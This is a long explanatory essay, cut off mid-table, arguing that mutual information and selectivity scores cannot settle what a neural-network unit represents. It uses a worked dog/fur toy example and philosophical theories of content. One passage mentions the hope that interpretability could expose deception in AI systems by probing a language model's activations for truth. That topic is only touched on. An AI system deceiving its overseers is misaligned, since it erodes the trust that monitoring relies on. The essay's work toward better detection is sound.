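# Why mutual information between a unit and a concept does not settle what the unit represents

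## What does it mean to ask what a unit is about?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing numbers through successive layers of simple elements. A training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights, often millions of them, until the outputs are right often enough. Because nobody writes the rules the network follows, anyone who wants to know how it works has to study it after training. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability do this by feeding inputs to a network, recording the numbers inside it, and trying to work out what its parts stand for. One part might stand for curves, for example, and another for dog snouts.

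Those verdicts usually rest on statistics, and mutual information is one of the most general. It measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Even if a unit's activity removes most of the uncertainty about whether a picture contains a dog, that does not establish that the unit represents dogs. The same activity may also remove a good deal of uncertainty about fur, and even more about something nobody checked. What the unit is about is a further question, one that philosophers have worked on for decades in the case of human and animal minds.

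A *unit* is one element of a network. It can be a neuron, a channel or a learned feature. A channel is many neurons that apply the same filter across an image, with their values pooled. A learned feature is a direction in the network's activity that a second algorithm picks out. For each input, a unit has a single number, its *activation*. A *concept* is a property that inputs have or lack, such as "contains a dog". Investigators use concepts as labels when they examine units.

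### Vehicle and content

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, uses the sentence "roses are red" to distinguish the marks on paper from the flowers and colour they are about. Philosophers call the state that represents something the *vehicle*, and what the state is about its *content*. In a network, the vehicle is an activation or a pattern of activations. Its content is whatever it stands for, and so what it can be right or wrong about.

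Interpretability researchers tend to use the word "feature" for both the vehicle and its content. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers. In both, a feature is sometimes something inside the network and sometimes something in the picture that the network detects, such as a dog's head. This ambiguity is usually harmless, but it makes it easy to believe that finding a vehicle also means finding its content. The essay's example of a question about content is whether a vision model represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things. Locating and measuring the vehicle can't answer that by itself.

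A prior worry is that a single unit may have no content at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes what makes a state a representation at all from what makes it represent one thing rather than another. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that if every unit takes part in representing every content, there is no a priori reason to expect any single unit to have a discrete meaning. This seems fair for raw neurons, and interpretability researchers have increasingly turned to more abstract or distributed parts, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes. But choosing different parts does not settle what they represent. Even if one were active for furry dogs and silent otherwise, it would still be an open question whether it is about dogs.

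### Tracking and representing

A unit *tracks* a property when its activation varies with the property, so that knowing one helps predict the other. This is an easy standard to meet. Shea gives the example of smoke coming from the windows of a house, which raises the probability of a fire inside, and points out that any representation carries this kind of information about very many conditions at once.

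Representing a condition takes more than carrying information about it. Fred Dretske, who brought information theory into this debate, used the word "indicate" to mark the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state indicates a condition in his sense only if the condition is actually present, so a state cannot misindicate, whereas a representation can be wrong. For example, smoke from a fog machine does not indicate fire, but a neighbour who sees it and calls the fire brigade represents the situation wrongly, by believing there is a fire.

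Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give an example of a different gap. A person looks at an apple and decides whether to eat it. One brain area carries information about the apple's ripeness and influences the decision. Activity also spills over into a second area that plays no part in processing ripeness. An experimenter could decode ripeness from the second area fairly well, but the person does not use that activity, and Pohl and colleagues do not count it as functioning as a representation.

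A claim that a particular unit has content, rather than merely tracking something, should meet the three requirements Shea sets for a theory of content.

The theory has to favour one content over its rivals. A dog is a member of the kind *dog*, but it is also brown, furry, and a medium-sized pliable object, and it reflects light in a particular pattern. In ordinary surroundings, a state that correlates with one of these will correlate with the others. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, describes a bird whose feeding movements depend on a state that, during learning, correlated to some degree with each of "housefly", "fly", "prey" and "small, dark, moving speck". Shea doesn't require perfectly precise contents, only contents definite enough to explain things, but a theory on which every state represents everything the system deals with would be hopeless.

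An account of what a state represents has to leave room for error. A state that normally occurs with dogs might also occur when an odd-looking fox walks by. The state is wrong if its content is *dog*, but right if its content is *dog or brown, furry physical object*. If we add sheep to the list, the state is also right when it occurs in response to a shaggy sheep in poor light. If we keep extending the list this way, the state can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the growing chain of "or"s. Buckner argues that Dretske's theory cannot easily make content definite while also allowing for error. If the theory requires a perfect correlation during learning, the content is definite, but mistakes during learning become impossible, and real learners make plenty. If it accepts a looser correlation, mistakes become possible again, but so do all the rival contents.

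The content of a representation must also help explain behaviour. If a man misses his train because he thinks it is fifteen minutes earlier than it is, his mistaken belief explains why he was late. Similarly, suppose a unit fires at a photograph of a fox and the network outputs "dog". If the unit represents dogs, then the unit made the error. If it represents fur, the unit was correct and the error lies in how the later layers used its output. An engineer repairing the network would start in a different place in each case, even though the activations are the same.

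Williams and colleagues argue at length that interpretability researchers should care what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or "cat-shaped things", and they want philosophical theories of content to guide the choice of experiments. The question matters because one hope for the field is that it will expose deception in AI systems by examining their internal states. Early attempts trained classifiers to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. Some researchers concluded that a successful classifier was detecting the model's beliefs. Philosophers objected that a state can carry information about truth without being a belief, if the system never uses that information.

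### Too little evidence, or nothing to find

Two investigators might agree on every recording they have of a unit and still disagree about its content. If there is a right answer but they lack the evidence to identify it, the problem is *underdetermination*. If there is no right answer, the problem is *indeterminacy*, and more recordings will never help. Shea similarly distinguishes the question of what gives a state its content from the question of how anyone can tell what that content is.

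The classic dispute over this contrast concerns W. V. O. Quine's work on translation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes. A translator hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She tests the translation "rabbit" by pointing to other animals and noting when the speaker assents. But wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so each assent fits "rabbit-part" equally well. Noam Chomsky replied that evidence never forces a single theory in any field, including physics, and that nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine thought Chomsky had missed that the choice of translation would stay open even if the whole physical theory of the world were settled. Since he also held that the physical facts fix all the facts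 there are, he concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

The argument depends mostly on that last premise and on the claim that translation really does stay open once the physics is settled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine thought the indeterminacy of single terms had a trivial proof, but in some late works he called the broader thesis about whole sentences a "conjecture".

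The word "indeterminacy" should be used sparingly for units in a network. When a score does not distinguish between "dog" and "furry dog", the unit's content is only underdetermined by that score. Pictures of hairless breeds might help, or a look at what later layers do with the activation. A claim of indeterminacy needs an argument that every relevant fact is in and both readings have survived. This is more feasible for a network than for a speaker in the jungle, since an investigator can often read every weight and rerun the network on any input (though some theories of content also count a system's history, which the weights do not record in full). The literature uses the word more loosely. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, for instance, writes of "epistemic indeterminacies" where the gap lies in what researchers know.

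### One unit and a thousand pictures

This example uses a made-up unit small enough to check by hand and a collection of 1,000 images, each counted once. The collection is the *reference distribution*. Every probability below is a frequency within it, so a different collection would give different numbers.

| | Fur visible | No fur visible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| No dog | 100 | 700 | 800 |
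| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

Unit U fires on the 190 pictures of a dog with visible fur and not on the other 810. For simplicity, U has only two values, 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain the value of a variable is before anyone looks. In bits, the formula is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over the possible values of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has 0. U fires with probability 0.19, so

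H(U) = −0.19 log₂ 0.19 − 0.81 log₂ 0.81 = 0.455 + 0.246 = 0.701 bits

or 0.7015 to four places. *Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty about U that remains, on average, after someone learns whether a concept C applies:

H(U|C) = −Σ p(c) Σ p(u|c) log₂ p(u|c)

The outer sum runs over the two cases, C present and C absent, and the inner one over the values of U. *Mutual information* is the difference that learning C makes:

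I(U;C) = H(U) − H(U|C)

Conditional entropy can't fall below zero, which gives a ceiling:

I(U;C) ≤ H(U)

No concept can have more than 0.701 bits of mutual information with U. A concept reaches that maximum only if knowing whether it applies determines whether U fires.

Now try "dog". Among the 200 dog pictures U fires on 190, or 95%, and the entropy within that group is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.286 bits. Among the 800 pictures without a dog U never fires, so no uncertainty remains there. Weighting each group by its share of the collection gives

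H(U|dog) = 0.2 × 0.286 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.0573

I(U;dog) = 0.7015 − 0.0573 = 0.644 bits

For "fur" the relevant group has 290 pictures, and U fires on 190 of them, about 65.5%. That is much closer to a coin toss, with an entropy of 0.929 bits. On the 710 pictures without fur U is always silent. So

H(U|fur) = 0.29 × 0.929 + 0.71 × 0 = 0.2695

I(U;fur) = 0.7015 − 0.2695 = 0.432 bits

Pohl and colleagues prefer proportions to raw bits, but both rank the concepts in the same order. The unit's mutual information with "dog" is 92% of H(U), and with "fur" it is 62%. As a share of each concept's entropy, it is 89% for "dog" and 50% for "fur".

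Mutual information is an average, and it helps to see what goes into it. *Pointwise mutual information* compares one particular value of U with one particular value of C:

pmi(u;c) = log₂ [p(u,c) / (p(u) p(c))] = log₂ [p(c|u) / p(c)]

When U fires, the probability of a dog jumps from 0.2 to 1, a pointwise value of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The probability of fur also jumps to 1, but from 0.29, which is worth 1.79 bits. When U is silent, the probability of a dog drops from 0.2 to about 0.012, for a value of −4.02 bits. Averaging the pointwise values for "dog" over the whole collection, each weighted by how often the combination occurs, gives back the earlier result:

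0.19 × 2.322 + 0.01 × (−4.018) + 0.80 × 0.304 = 0.644 bits

The last term comes from the 800 pictures with no dog, on which U was inactive. It supplies more than a third of the total.

Mutual information is also symmetric, so I(U;C) equals I(C;U). A unit U may represent dogs, but no dog represents U, so mutual information alone can't capture the direction of representation.

"Dog" does better than "fur" on every one of these figures, and an investigator with only those two labels would probably call U a "dog detector". Yet if U is meant to detect dogs, it failed to fire on ten of the thousand pictures when it should have, and if it is meant to detect fur, it missed a hundred. With the label "dog with visible fur", there are no misses, and the mutual information reaches the full 0.701 bits. Is U about dogs, fur, furry dogs, or something else that nobody put in the table?

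## Why does a high mutual information score fit more than one concept?

The label "dog with visible fur" reached the ceiling of 0.701 bits for unit U. Many other labels also reach it, including some that have nothing to do with dogs. Mutual information depends only on how often each value of one variable occurs together with each value of the other. Two situations with the same frequencies therefore get the same score, even if they differ in ways that matter a good deal to what U is about.

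### Different concepts, same pictures

Suppose every furry dog in the collection wears a collar and nothing else in it does. An investigator who tries the label "collar" gets this table:

| | Collar | No collar |
|---|---|---|
| U fires | 190 | 0 |
| U silent | 0 | 810 |

The table for "furry dog" has the same four numbers, so both labels score 0.701 bits. Rathkopf (2017) notes in *Neural Information and the Problem of Objectivity* that the joint probabilities logically entail the mutual information. Two concepts that apply to exactly the same pictures must therefore have the same score.

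Something similar to the toy collar example could happen in a hospital. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a network that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. One of its neurons responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images, but people think it represents cloudy patches in the lung. If that hospital supplied nearly all the cloudy lungs in the collection, the labels "hospital markings" and "cloudy patches" would have nearly the same table and score.

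It is also easy to construct concepts with the same score. If the collection has no polar bears or steam trains, "furry dog or polar bear" and "furry dog or steam train" both score 0.701 bits, the same as "furry dog" alone. This is the disjunction problem again, since adding any number of alternatives that are absent from the collection leaves the score unchanged.

Some concepts occur together in every possible dataset. Wherever there is a dog, there are also undetached parts of a dog, as in Quine's rabbit example, so "dog" and "undetached dog-part" have the same mutual information score for every unit in every network.

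### Swapping on and off

Suppose a second unit, V, is silent exactly where U fires and fires everywhere else. V has the same mutual information with each concept as U, at 0.644 bits for "dog", 0.432 for "fur" and 0.701 for "furry dog". The entropy formula adds up a term for each value of a variable, so swapping which value is written as 1 and which as 0 doesn't change the total.

Swapping firing and silence does matter to someone interpreting the unit, though. Someone who took V's firing to mean "dog" and its silence to mean "no dog" would be right about only ten of the thousand pictures (the dogs with no visible fur). The same rule applied to U is right about 990. Labels can also be swapped for their opposites. "Anything but a furry dog" scores 0.701 bits with U, although U is silent on every picture that label fits.

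In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare a person with normal vision to one wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer at first makes mistakes such as reaching to the left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that the wearer's visual system misrepresents where things are. But flipping an image loses nothing, so the wearer's internal states carry as much information about the scene as the other person's do. Baker and colleagues conclude that if a representation is any state that carries information, there are no grounds for blaming the wearer's mistakes on misrepresentation.

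The wearer makes mistakes because the visual states no longer match the reaching movements that depend on them. If the wearer adapts and starts reaching correctly, the mistakes stop, but the amount of information stays the same throughout.

A network's connections may contain some of the information that mutual information scores leave out. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) observes that a conventional code has no meaning without an outside decoder. He defines the ambiguity of a representation R as H(I|R), the uncertainty about its interpretation I that remains once R is known. He then trained networks to classify handwritten digits and tried to identify which digit each output neuron stood for, using only the relations in the network's connectivity. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. He identified every digit correctly in networks trained with dropout,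 which silences random neurons during training, but only 38% in networks with standard training, although both kinds classified digits equally well.

That improves on the scores, which would not have separated the digits at all under relabelling. But the people who trained the network assigned each output neuron a digit, so a guess about what one represents can be checked. U is in the middle of a network and has no assigned meaning to check a guess against.

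### The choice of pictures

Now change the collection and leave the unit alone. The original had 10 dogs with no visible fur and 100 furry things that were not dogs. Swap those two numbers:

| | Fur visible | No fur visible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 190 | 100 | 290 |
| No dog | 10 | 700 | 710 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

U still fires on the 190 furry dogs and nothing else, so H(U) is still 0.7015 bits. Among the 200 pictures with fur, U fires on 95%, and among the 290 with dogs, it fires on about 65.5%. The two labels have traded places:

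I(U;fur) = 0.7015 − 0.2 × 0.286 = 0.644 bits

I(U;dog) = 0.7015 − 0.29 × 0.929 = 0.432 bits

An investigator with these pictures and the same two labels would call U a fur detector. If each of the two cells held 55 pictures, both labels would have the same mutual information with U, 0.513 bits.

With a more lopsided collection of pictures, the investigator can make either label score the maximum and the other score 0. Suppose she uses only the 200 dog pictures from the original collection. Every picture has a dog in it, so learning that there is a dog removes no uncertainty about U, and "dog" scores 0. "Fur" scores 0.286 bits, which is all the entropy U has on those pictures. If she uses only the 290 furry pictures, "fur" scores 0 and "dog" scores 0.929 bits, again the maximum.

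Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, accepts this kind of dependence as a feature of any meaning that rests on correlation. In a world with constant fire and only occasional smoke, he writes, smoke would not mean fire. Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, treats a similar dependence as an objection to saying that a neuron encodes an experimental parameter, because the code depends on details of the experiment that the neuron's spike count does not carry. The same applies to U, whose firing raises the log probability of a dog by 2.32 bits in the original collection and by log₂(1/0.29), or 1.79 bits, in the swapped one. U's activation is 1 in both cases, so it does not show which collection the picture came from.

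The pictures used to train the network and the pictures it processes in use are both obvious candidates for the right collection, but they can differ, and then someone has to decide which counts. Rathkopf argues more generally that the probabilities are never simply given. Experimenters have to choose the stimuli and the background conditions, and they can justify the choice only if they already know something about what the neuron is for.

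### The choice of labels

Most methods for naming a unit pick a winner from a list. Yan and colleagues put many of them into one formula:

ĉ = argmax sim(f, c), for c in C

Here f is the unit's activation, C is the list of candidate concepts, and sim is whatever measure of similarity the investigator prefers. The winner ĉ is the concept on the list with the highest similarity. A concept that isn't on the list can't win. For U, with mutual information as the measure, one extra candidate changes the result in both collections:

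| Candidate | Original collection | Swapped collection |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.644 | 0.432 |
| Fur | 0.432 | 0.644 |
| Furry dog | **0.701** | **0.701** |

"Furry dog" has the highest score both times, but only until someone tests a concept involving collars. It is also the rule that defines U, and nobody would know the rule in advance for a unit in a real network.

The list of concepts a study tests can be quite specialised. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) uses mutual information to look for interpretable neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The data came from hospital emergency departments, and the concepts were diagnostic codes. For each neuron and code, Knauer and Rodner calculated how unusual the neuron's mutual information was among all the neurons, then divided that value by the total for all the codes on the list. They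 warn that the result accounts only for the listed concepts and tends to be higher when the list is shorter.

One of their best matches paired a neuron in the eighth layer with the code for transport accidents. Knauer and Rodner then looked at which of the model's inputs were most informative about that neuron's activity when the code was present. They found recent hospital stays, oxygen saturation and a score for how urgent the case is, and they suggest that the neuron may encode signs of a chest injury from an accident. They may be right, but "urgent case" was not tested as a match because the urgency score is not a diagnostic code.

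Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, defends a theory that bases content on mutual information, but even he does not think the measure can determine which contents to consider. He argues that an investigator first needs to know the system's function to narrow the possible contents to those that could help explain what the system does.

### No concept can outscore the picture

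A dog can affect U only by way of the picture. Write X for the exact picture the network receives, so that the chain runs from concept to input to unit:

C → X → U

Anyone who already knows X learns nothing further about U from being told C. In symbols, I(U;C|X) = 0. Now consider everything that C and X together carry about U. There are two ways of splitting it up, depending on which of them comes first:

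I(U;C,X) = I(U;C) + I(U;X|C)

I(U;C,X) = I(U;X) + I(U;C|X)

The last term of the second line is zero. Since both lines describe the same quantity,

I(U;C) = I(U;X) − I(U;X|C)

Mutual information is never negative, with or without a condition, so

I(U;C) ≤ I(U;X)

This is the *data-processing inequality*. The proof assumes only that C makes no difference to U once X is fixed, so it holds whether the dog caused the picture or an annotator looked at the picture afterwards and typed "dog".

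An ordinary trained network gives the same activation every time it runs on the same picture. Knowing the input X therefore removes all uncertainty about U, so H(U|X) = 0 and I(U;X) = H(U) = 0.701 bits, the highest possible score. (If the network has some randomness in it, I(U;X) falls below H(U), but still no concept can exceed it.) "Dog" scores 0.057 bits less than the input and "fur" 0.270 bits less, which are the conditional entropies from the original calculation. "Furry dog" scores the same as the input, so no concept in the outside world can score higher.

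We can turn the exact picture, which is not itself a concept, into one by defining the property "has one of the pixel patterns that make U fire." This property reaches the ceiling of 0.701 bits in every collection, and every unit that is either on or off has such a property. The activations in the layer just before U also reach the ceiling, because they too determine whether U fires.

Baker and colleagues describe a similar case in biology. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a darker one. Such a cell might represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a small piece of texture. If representing something only requires carrying information about it, the cell plausibly represents all three. The boundary affects the cell only through the image, so the cell's mutual information with the boundary can at most equal its mutual information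 with the image. Anyone who claims that the cell represents the boundary therefore needs a reason other than the score. Critics of information-based theories complain that the contents these theories assign tend to be too close to the sensory surface.

### An average has no particular picture in it

The figure of 0.644 bits measures how strongly two variables, U and "dog", are related across a thousand pictures, averaging over the pictures where U fires and those where it doesn't. Suppose U fires tomorrow at a photograph of a fox. Whether that is a mistake depends on what that particular firing represents, which the average doesn't determine.

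Pointwise values get a step closer, because they keep U's two states apart. For the original collection, in bits:

| | Dog | Fur | Furry dog | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U fires | 2.32 | 1.79 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| U silent | −4.02 | −1.23 | −∞ | −∞ |

The infinities appear because U is never silent on a picture with a furry dog or a collar, so when U is silent, the probability of either is zero. Isaac proposes that a state's meaning is a whole row of this kind, continued for every possible event. He says that averaging over the row "erases the particular content". Mutual information averages over the entries in each row and then over the rows.

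The row for U's firing still has four positive numbers, two of which are equal. It has no entry for any particular photograph, so U's firing at the fox has the same row as its firing at a poodle.

### What more pictures would settle

Some of this looks like a complaint about small samples, and in part it is. Yan and colleagues work out how quickly the sampling error shrinks. They assume a random sample of n pictures and a finite list of |C| candidates. For the simplest measure of similarity, accuracy, which is the share of pictures on which the unit and the concept agree, they use the margin

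r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the winning concept's true accuracy is within 2r of the best on the list. The error is proportional to 1/√n, so using four times as many pictures halves it.

If the original collection's frequencies are the true ones, U agrees with "furry dog" on all pictures, with "dog" on 99% and with "fur" on 90%. For these three candidates, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence that "furry dog" will rank above "dog" once the sample has about 96,000 pictures, which is a worst-case figure. But a random sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one dog without visible fur, and one is enough to break the tie.

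The gap between "furry dog" and "collar" is zero, so no value of n is large enough. Yan and colleagues also have a procedure that produces a short set of labels guaranteed, with a known probability, to contain the right one. The procedure explicitly assumes that the right concept is on the list of candidates and that it beats every rival by some fixed margin. For U, a list without "furry dog" violates the first assumption, and a collection in which only furry dogs wear collars violates the second.

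The procedure repeatedly samples the existing pictures with replacement and names the unit again each time. In a test with 100 such samples on neurons from ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, one naming method gave fairly stable and concrete labels. Another gave more varied ones, some as abstract as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Stability under this test is useful, but the test can't separate fur from collars, because every furry dog in the original pictures wears a collar and resampling adds no new pictures.

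Whether more pictures would separate "collar" from "furry dog" depends on where the pictures come from. If one in ten furry dogs in the wider world has no collar, a modest random sample will include some of them. If all the pictures come from a dog show that requires collars, more pictures from that show won't help, and the investigator has to find or make other kinds, such as a picture of a cat wearing a collar. No picture will separate "dog" from "undetached dog-part".

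A larger sample doesn't solve the problem of swapping on and off, because U and V have matching scores at any sample size. It makes the score more precise for one source of pictures but doesn't show which source to use. It also doesn't add labels to the list, though we can detect a gap from the scores. If the best label's score for an on-off unit stays clearly below H(U) as the sample grows, the list is missing a better description, as with "dog" at 92%. The data-processing inequality is a theorem, so it holds for any amount of data. We also learn no more about the fox from an average over a million pictures than from an average over a thousand.

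### Is communication theory silent about content?

In the 1948 paper that founded the mathematical theory of communication, Claude Shannon wrote that messages often have meaning but that these "semantic aspects" are irrelevant to the engineering problem. Many philosophers have concluded that the theory can measure how much information a signal carries but can't identify what it is about. There is a good case that this conclusion is too strong.

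Isaac calls the philosophers' conclusion "lore" and thinks it is wrong. He traces a second origin of the theory to Alan Turing's wartime work at Bletchley Park, where the aim was to infer Enigma settings from encrypted messages. Turing measured how strongly a piece of evidence favours a hypothesis using the log ratio of probabilities now called pointwise mutual information. Isaac considers the full list of these ratios a real kind of content, the kind that smoke has when it means fire.

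Isaac also cites a practical success. The computer scientist John Bullinaria and the psychologist Joseph Levy represented each word by a list of such ratios, based on which other words occur nearby, and tested many variants on tasks such as choosing synonyms. The best variant replaced negative ratios with zeros. The unmodified lists did worst, which he attributes to samples too small to give reliable frequencies for rare combinations. He cautions that the lists capture what words convey about each other, which is not the same as what they convey about the world.

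Isaac's account gives an individual state content and gives meaning a direction, from the sign to what it signifies. It does not give the state a single referent, and Isaac doesn't claim that it does. Smoke means fire, danger and low visibility all at once. A sign can also rarely be wrong on this account. If damp grass smoulders without a flame, the smoke still makes fire more probable, and since that is all it meant, it meant nothing false. Isaac suggests that error might be possible where the frequencies themselves change over time and a sign keeps its old ratios after they no longer fit, but he leaves the details for later work.

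Another defence is that Shannon's remark was about messages before anyone encodes them. A telegraph company can ignore whether a message is a love letter or gibberish, because only the frequencies of the letters affect the cost of sending it. But the dots and dashes on the wire stand for letters. In Morse code a single dot stands for E, and a clerk who writes down T has made a mistake. The theory's results on efficient coding, such as the minimum number of symbols needed to record a message, make sense only if the symbols stand for something.

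Someone making this defence can accept everything above about mutual information. Bees find their way by the position of the sun and by other bees' waggle dances. Both correlate with something useful, and mutual information applies to both, but only the dance evolved to inform anyone. The defender argues that communication theory also includes a sender, a code, and a receiver with a task to perform.

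Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and sends 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The mutual information between coin and signal is 1 bit. It would also be 1 bit under the opposite code, but a 1 would then mean tails. Once the code is known, each signal has a definite meaning, and under the first code a receiver who writes "tails" on getting a 1 is wrong. That settles the problem about on and off, and it fits the prism case, where the rest of the wearer's brain is still using the old code.

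Nobody wrote a code for U, but training adjusted the layers before and after it together, so one could treat the earlier layers as the sender and the later ones as the receiver. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related suggestion, drawing on theories that tie a state's content to its function for the parts of the system that use it.

Even the number of bits can depend on the receiver, as Rathkopf shows with an imagined nocturnal animal. The animal has a neuron with one state for bright light, one for dusk and one for dark, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the neuron has 1.5 bits of mutual information with the light. If the motor neuron that receives its signals responds identically to the dusk and dark states, he argues, the two should count as one state, and the figure drops to 1 bit. The original figure was calculated correctly but is irrelevant to how the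 animal moves. Rathkopf does not think the corrected figure has anything to do with meaning either. He calls the 81 bits per second that physiologists report for one neuron in the blowfly's visual system "orthogonal" to whatever the neuron's signals mean.

His correction merges states of the neuron that the receiver treats alike. When two properties of the world go with the same state, it doesn't settle which one the state represents, and that question remains for U. U's firing stands for a furry dog if the source's two outcomes are "furry dog" and "anything else", but for a collar if they are "collar" and "no collar". A telegraph engineer doesn't have this problem because she knows which alphabet she is sending.

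## Do selectivity scores and decoders narrow the choice?

Researchers who label units usually compute something simpler than mutual information. Some of these scores treat firing and silence differently, so they distinguish U from V, the unit that is silent exactly where U fires. But some scores favor the label "dog" and others favor "fur".

### Four scores for one unit

The *class selectivity index* compares a unit's average activation on pictures of a class A with its average on all the other pictures:

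index = (μ_A − μ_notA) / (μ_A + μ_notA)

*Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) computes the selectivity index for whichever class has the highest average activation. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. U's average activation is 0.95 on the dog pictures and 0 on the rest, so its index for "dog" is 0.95/0.95 = 1. Its average is 0.655 on the furry pictures and 0 on the rest, so its index for "fur" is also 0.655/0.655 = 1.

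The denominator causes the tie. The plain difference between the two averages is 0.95 for "dog" and 0.655 for "fur", but when a unit is silent outside the class, the difference equals the sum, so dividing one by the other always gives 1. Any concept broad enough to cover everything U fires at therefore scores 1, including "animal". Leavitt and Morcos worked with classes that exclude one another, so at most one of them could reach 1, whereas "dog" and "fur" can both reach it because a picture can show both.

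*Precision among firing inputs* is the share of the pictures a unit fires on that show the concept. All 190 pictures U fires on show both a dog and fur, so its precision is 100% for both concepts.

*Intersection over union* is the number of pictures where the unit fires and the concept applies, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. That gives 190/200 = 0.95 for "dog" and 190/290 = 0.655 for "fur". Network Dissection, an influential labelling method from 2017, applies the same measure to pixels, comparing the region of a picture where a channel is active with a map of where a concept appears. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the method counts a channel as a detector if the overlap exceeds 0.04. U would pass easily for both concepts, although 0.04 is harder to reach with pixels than with whole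 pictures, because outlines rarely match well.

*Decoding accuracy* is the share of pictures for which a decoder predicts the concept correctly. The best decoder that uses only U guesses that the concept is present when U fires and absent when it doesn't, so its accuracy is the agreement rate given earlier, 99% for "dog" and 90% for "fur". Always guessing "no dog" would be right 80% of the time, and always guessing "no fur" would be right 71% of the time.

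| Score | Dog | Fur | Furry dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision among firing inputs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Intersection over union | 0.95 | 0.655 | 1 |
| Decoding accuracy | 99% | 90% | 100% |

"Dog" and "fur" tie on two of the scores. "Dog" leads by nine percentage points on accuracy and by almost 0.3 on overlap. The gap looks smaller on accuracy because accuracy counts the 700 pictures with neither a dog nor fur as correct. If we add 9,000 pictures of empty beaches, on which U is inactive, accuracy rises to 99.9% for "dog" and 99% for "fur", while the overlaps stay the same.

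For V and "dog", the index formula gives −0.90, precision is 1.2%, and the overlap is 0.01, so nobody using these scores would call V a dog detector. Decoding accuracy is still 99%, because a decoder can learn to predict "dog" when V is silent.

The choice of pictures still matters. In the swapped collection, which has 100 dogs without visible fur and 10 furry things that aren't dogs, "fur" gets the 0.95 and the 99%, and "dog" gets the 0.655 and the 90%. The index and precision are at their maximum for both labels in both collections, but only because they don't depend on the pictures on which the labels differ.

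### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Real units have graded activations, which gives the scores more room to disagree. In 2020, Gale and colleagues measured this disagreement in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They recorded about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers on 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. One unit looked like a monarch butterfly detector because 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed monarchs and its class selectivity index was 0.92. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch photographs, and on 72 monarch photographs the unit's activation was zero. When they lowered the threshold to the best trade-off between catching monarchs and rejecting everything else, more than 99% of the photographs above it showed something else.

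Some of this follows from the number of photographs. Sixty photographs could include at most 5% of the 1,241 monarchs. Since only about one photograph in 580 showed a monarch, a unit that fired on every monarch and on a tenth of everything else would fire on nearly 60 other photographs for each monarch. The result for another unit is harder to explain this way. It also favoured monarchs, with an index of 0.9 and a precision of 0.97, but at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the monarchs did. No other unit in the analysis did better on this test.

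For each of several thousand units, Gale and colleagues also generated 100 images designed to excite the unit as much as possible, and asked people whether the images had an object in common. For one channel, people answered "dogs", and the photograph that excited the channel most showed a flat-coated retriever. But the index uses the class with the highest average activation, which was "monitor". Gale and colleagues concluded that the monarch unit responds to unknown features that are more frequent in monarchs than in other classes.

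The unit most informative about a concept can also be more informative about another concept. In their study of a model for tabular data, Knauer and Rodner found a first-layer neuron that no other neuron exceeded in mutual information with the code for transport accidents. Its selectivity for that code was only 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it was unusually informative about other codes too. The highest selectivity they found was 0.73, and they concluded that none of the neurons responded almost exclusively to one concept.

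Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested these scores. Their motivating example is a unit that fires at two dogs and a cat but not at a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Precision, the share of the pictures the unit fires at that show the concept, is perfect for both "pet" and "animal". (They call this score "recall" because they ask how well the concept predicts the unit, not the reverse.) The share of a concept's pictures that the unit fires at is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Intersection over union is perfect only for "pet".

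They turned the example into two tests. In the first, they delete half of the labels of a unit's correct concept at random, which makes the concept too narrow. In the second, they add random wrong labels to the correct concept until it has twice as many, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. They tested 18 scores in eight settings, covering vision and language models. For five of these scores, the table gives the share of units on which the score fell noticeably.

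| Score | Concept too narrow | Concept too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Precision among firing inputs | 98.7% | 0.0% |
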